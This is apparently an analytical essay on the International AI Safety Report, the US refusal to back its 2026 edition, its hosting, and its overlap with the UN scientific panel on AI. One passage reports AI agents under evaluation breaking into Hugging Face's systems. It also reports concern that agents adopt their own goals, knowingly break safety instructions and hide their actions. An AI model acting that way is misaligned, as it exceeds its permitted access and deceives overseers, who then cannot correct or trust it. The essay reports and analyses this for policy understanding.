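When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason remains unclear, and the Commerce Department, which had supplied the American panel member, did not answer a request for comment.

The rules do not ask governments to sign anything, so "sign" is an odd word here. The US probably only declined to be listed as a supporter.

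The refusal is therefore unlikely to have changed the text much. American officials had already commented, and they could not have blocked a sentence if they had stayed. The report did not lose any secret evidence either, since the process had no means of using classified or proprietary data, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out in 2024. American researchers still helped to write the report, and Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues also list Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers.

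The US also appears to have kept its commitment. The Statement committed countries to support the development of one report, and the US had a panel member throughout the work on the 2025 Report.

Losing US support weakens the report politically. The Statement was meant to give governments a shared understanding of the risks, and the country with the most advanced AI companies no longer backs the result. An American official who dislikes a finding can now point out that the US did not back the report. Other governments may find it harder to use the report as common ground in talks with Washington. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, urges the UK to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but adds that this needs support from both the US and China.

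### The search for a permanent home

The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the report's Secretariat until "a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to its web page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues. Bengio would stay on as chair "for 2025". The promise has no deadline and does not make anyone responsible for finding the new home.

The Secretariat was still based in the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

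The UK seems to have expected more editions. It moved the report from the government's website to a separate one, with a notice that "future reports" would appear there. But the forewords to the 2026 Report do not mention a third edition. In one, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, commits the UK in general terms to international partnerships and scientific collaboration. Bengio went further when he presented the report at the Delhi summit on 20 February. He said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), though that does not commit him to chairing another edition.

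Pouget and colleagues had warned about this in August 2024, when the report's first mandate had only months to run. They called the Interim Report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but they had several criticisms:

- Its scope left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people.
- It covered only risks, although many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits.
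- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich.
- The public had no way to submit views.

They took the one-year mandate as a tacit admission that later editions might need a different form.

Some of this has improved. Reviewers of the 2026 Report included the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and dozens of other outside organisations. But the number of countries has not grown, and the scope has narrowed.

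Pouget and colleagues proposed giving the report a permanent host with long-term funding. They judged three possible hosts on competence, independence, inclusiveness and robustness (the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes). None did well on all four criteria.

The international network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor, because the British institute had hosted the first report. The network was rated strong on robustness but weak on inclusiveness, since its members were a small group of friendly countries that did not include China. The OECD had the best record of producing yearly expert reports, but it generally works by consensus among its 38 members and was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental body that coordinates scientific organisations worldwide, was strong on independence and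 inclusiveness but weak on funding, which often arrives project by project.

The American refusal makes the International Science Council look like a better choice than it did in 2024, provided that someone pays for it. Pouget and colleagues thought serious disagreements between the institutes were unlikely because their work was technical, but the US has since refused to back a technical report. At the OECD, where the US is a member, a single government can hold up decisions that need consensus. The Council would still need to build the relationships with AI companies that the British institute already has.

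### The UN's own panel

Pouget and colleagues advised against making the UN the host because they doubted it could match the British institute's technical depth. But the UN was already planning its own scientific report, and they said a UN-led report was probably the most viable option if only one process could survive.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN Panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a forum for all member states. It can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects.

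More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and they serve in a personal capacity. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the US asked for a recorded vote on the appointments on 12 February, nine days after the 2026 Report came out. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This is an objection to the UN's powers, and the UN does not run Bengio's report, so it does not supply the missing explanation for the refusal to back that report.

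Two Americans nevertheless sit on the UN Panel, according to the member list in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The panel also has two members from China and one from Russia, which has no seat on Bengio's advisory panel. Ukraine abstained in the vote because of the Russian member, whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to a state-owned bank.

The British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. The UK had settled the same matters for Bengio's report in the Principles and Procedures.

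The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, health, farming, the economy, human rights and child safety. The Panel warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes much the same "evidence dilemma" as the 2026 Report.

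The panel's first brief followed on 21 September. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

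The members found that OpenAI and Hugging Face's immediate lesson was the mundane one that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not accept uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

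### Duplicates or complements?

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | UK chair's statement, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Experts | Writers chosen by Bengio, advisers nominated by governments and international organisations | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly until February 2029 |
| Subject | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
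| Staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |

In principle, the two bodies divide the subject sensibly. Bengio narrowed the 2026 Report partly to complement the UN Panel, which has taken on many of the subjects he dropped. The UN's answer to the charge of duplication is less convincing. The UN claims in its FAQ that the panel fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses" and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The FAQ does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had already reached its second full edition.

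The September brief also crosses the dividing line, since loss of control has its own section in the 2026 Report.

The two efforts also share people. Besides Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers on the 2026 Report and are members of the UN Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, and in July 2025 he represented the UN on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts so that the two efforts would fit together. But the overlap makes the UN Panel a weaker check on Bengio's report than a separate group would be. When both warn that safeguards are falling behind, a minister is not hearing two fully independent opinions.

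The bigger problem is that the UN did not build the IPCC-style process that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might weaken the content on risk and still lack the political legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN chose a scientist-led process anyway, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

So far, the first worry looks misplaced. The September brief is blunt, and the panel has worked quickly because it does not have to wait for governments. The second worry is more serious, because no government has accepted the findings line by line in either process. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July, ended with countries still divided over the "scope, priorities and institutional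 forms of AI governance".

The UN Panel has a firmer place in diplomacy than Bengio's report. It must present its findings at every Global Dialogue, and the next is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must also seek common understandings among governments on the priorities for AI governance, in time for a UN review in September 2027. Each edition of Bengio's report has had a summit to be presented at, but the Statement set out nothing for governments to do afterwards.

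The best reason to keep both is that Bengio's report goes deeper. Its writing team of more than 30 people works on a single subject, with support from an institute that tests advanced models. The UN Panel's 40 members have to cover topics ranging from farming to child safety. The panel could probably take over the short, fast briefs if Bengio's report lost its host, but it would struggle to replace a full technical review of frontier risks.

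### Traces in policy

It is easier to show that governments have received the report than that they have acted on it. Bengio's team presented an edition at each summit after Bletchley. Australia's industry department republished the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on its own website and named the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. This official circulation is useful, but it doesn't show that the report changed any policy.

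The Paris summit of February 2025 suggests that presenting a report to governments may not achieve much. The 2025 Report had come out less than two weeks earlier, with the US still on the panel. Yet *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft of the summit statement as having only "the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims". RUSI cites a Times article reporting that the US had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI and the United Nations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The UK, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign for a different reason, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

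The G7, a group of large rich democracies, has also scaled back its concern with AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity, according to an article in Lawfare. No scientific report could easily have prevented that. The shift makes it hard to judge the report by the wording of summit texts, because governments might have said even less about safety without the report.

At the Delhi session on the 2026 Report, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave an example of a government acting on a risk that Bengio had raised. Singapore had passed a law the year before requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. Teo presented the law as Singapore's answer to a known problem and did not credit the report. It is also unclear whether the report influenced the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Bengio and colleagues write that a few jurisdictions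 have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements, but they do not claim to have caused this.

The UN Panel is a more plausible case of influence, though an indirect one. The UN traces the panel's origins to its own advisory body and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, and does not mention Bletchley. Still, the panel's members chose the chair of the Bletchley report as one of their leaders, and their account of the evidence problem closely resembles his. Even if the idea for the panel came from elsewhere, the UN seems to have drawn experienced people and a way of framing the issue from the report.

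One obstacle to wider use is the ban on recommendations. According to Digital Watch's summary of the Delhi session, Bengio and Nelson agreed that a layer of "policy options" was missing between the scientific evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible measures and their likely consequences without favouring any. This would probably comply with the Statement, since a list of options is not a recommendation, and it would be much more useful to a minister drafting a bill. Choosing the options would be difficult, however, because leaving out a measure that one government wants could look like a recommendation against it.

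Doubts about the report's balance may limit its influence too. Seoighe had already objected to the Interim Report's tone, and Pouget and colleagues thought that covering only risks might put off countries that mainly want to benefit from AI. Bengio's views add to these doubts. When the UN Panel released its preliminary report, he warned that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed talk of an existential threat from AI as nonsense.

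Bengio and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the 2026 Report. They acknowledge that AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, and argue that people will not get its full benefits unless someone manages the risks. The team also included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, both well known for doubting dramatic predictions about AI. Critics who object to the missing benefits are mostly objecting to the Statement, which asked for a report on capabilities and risks.
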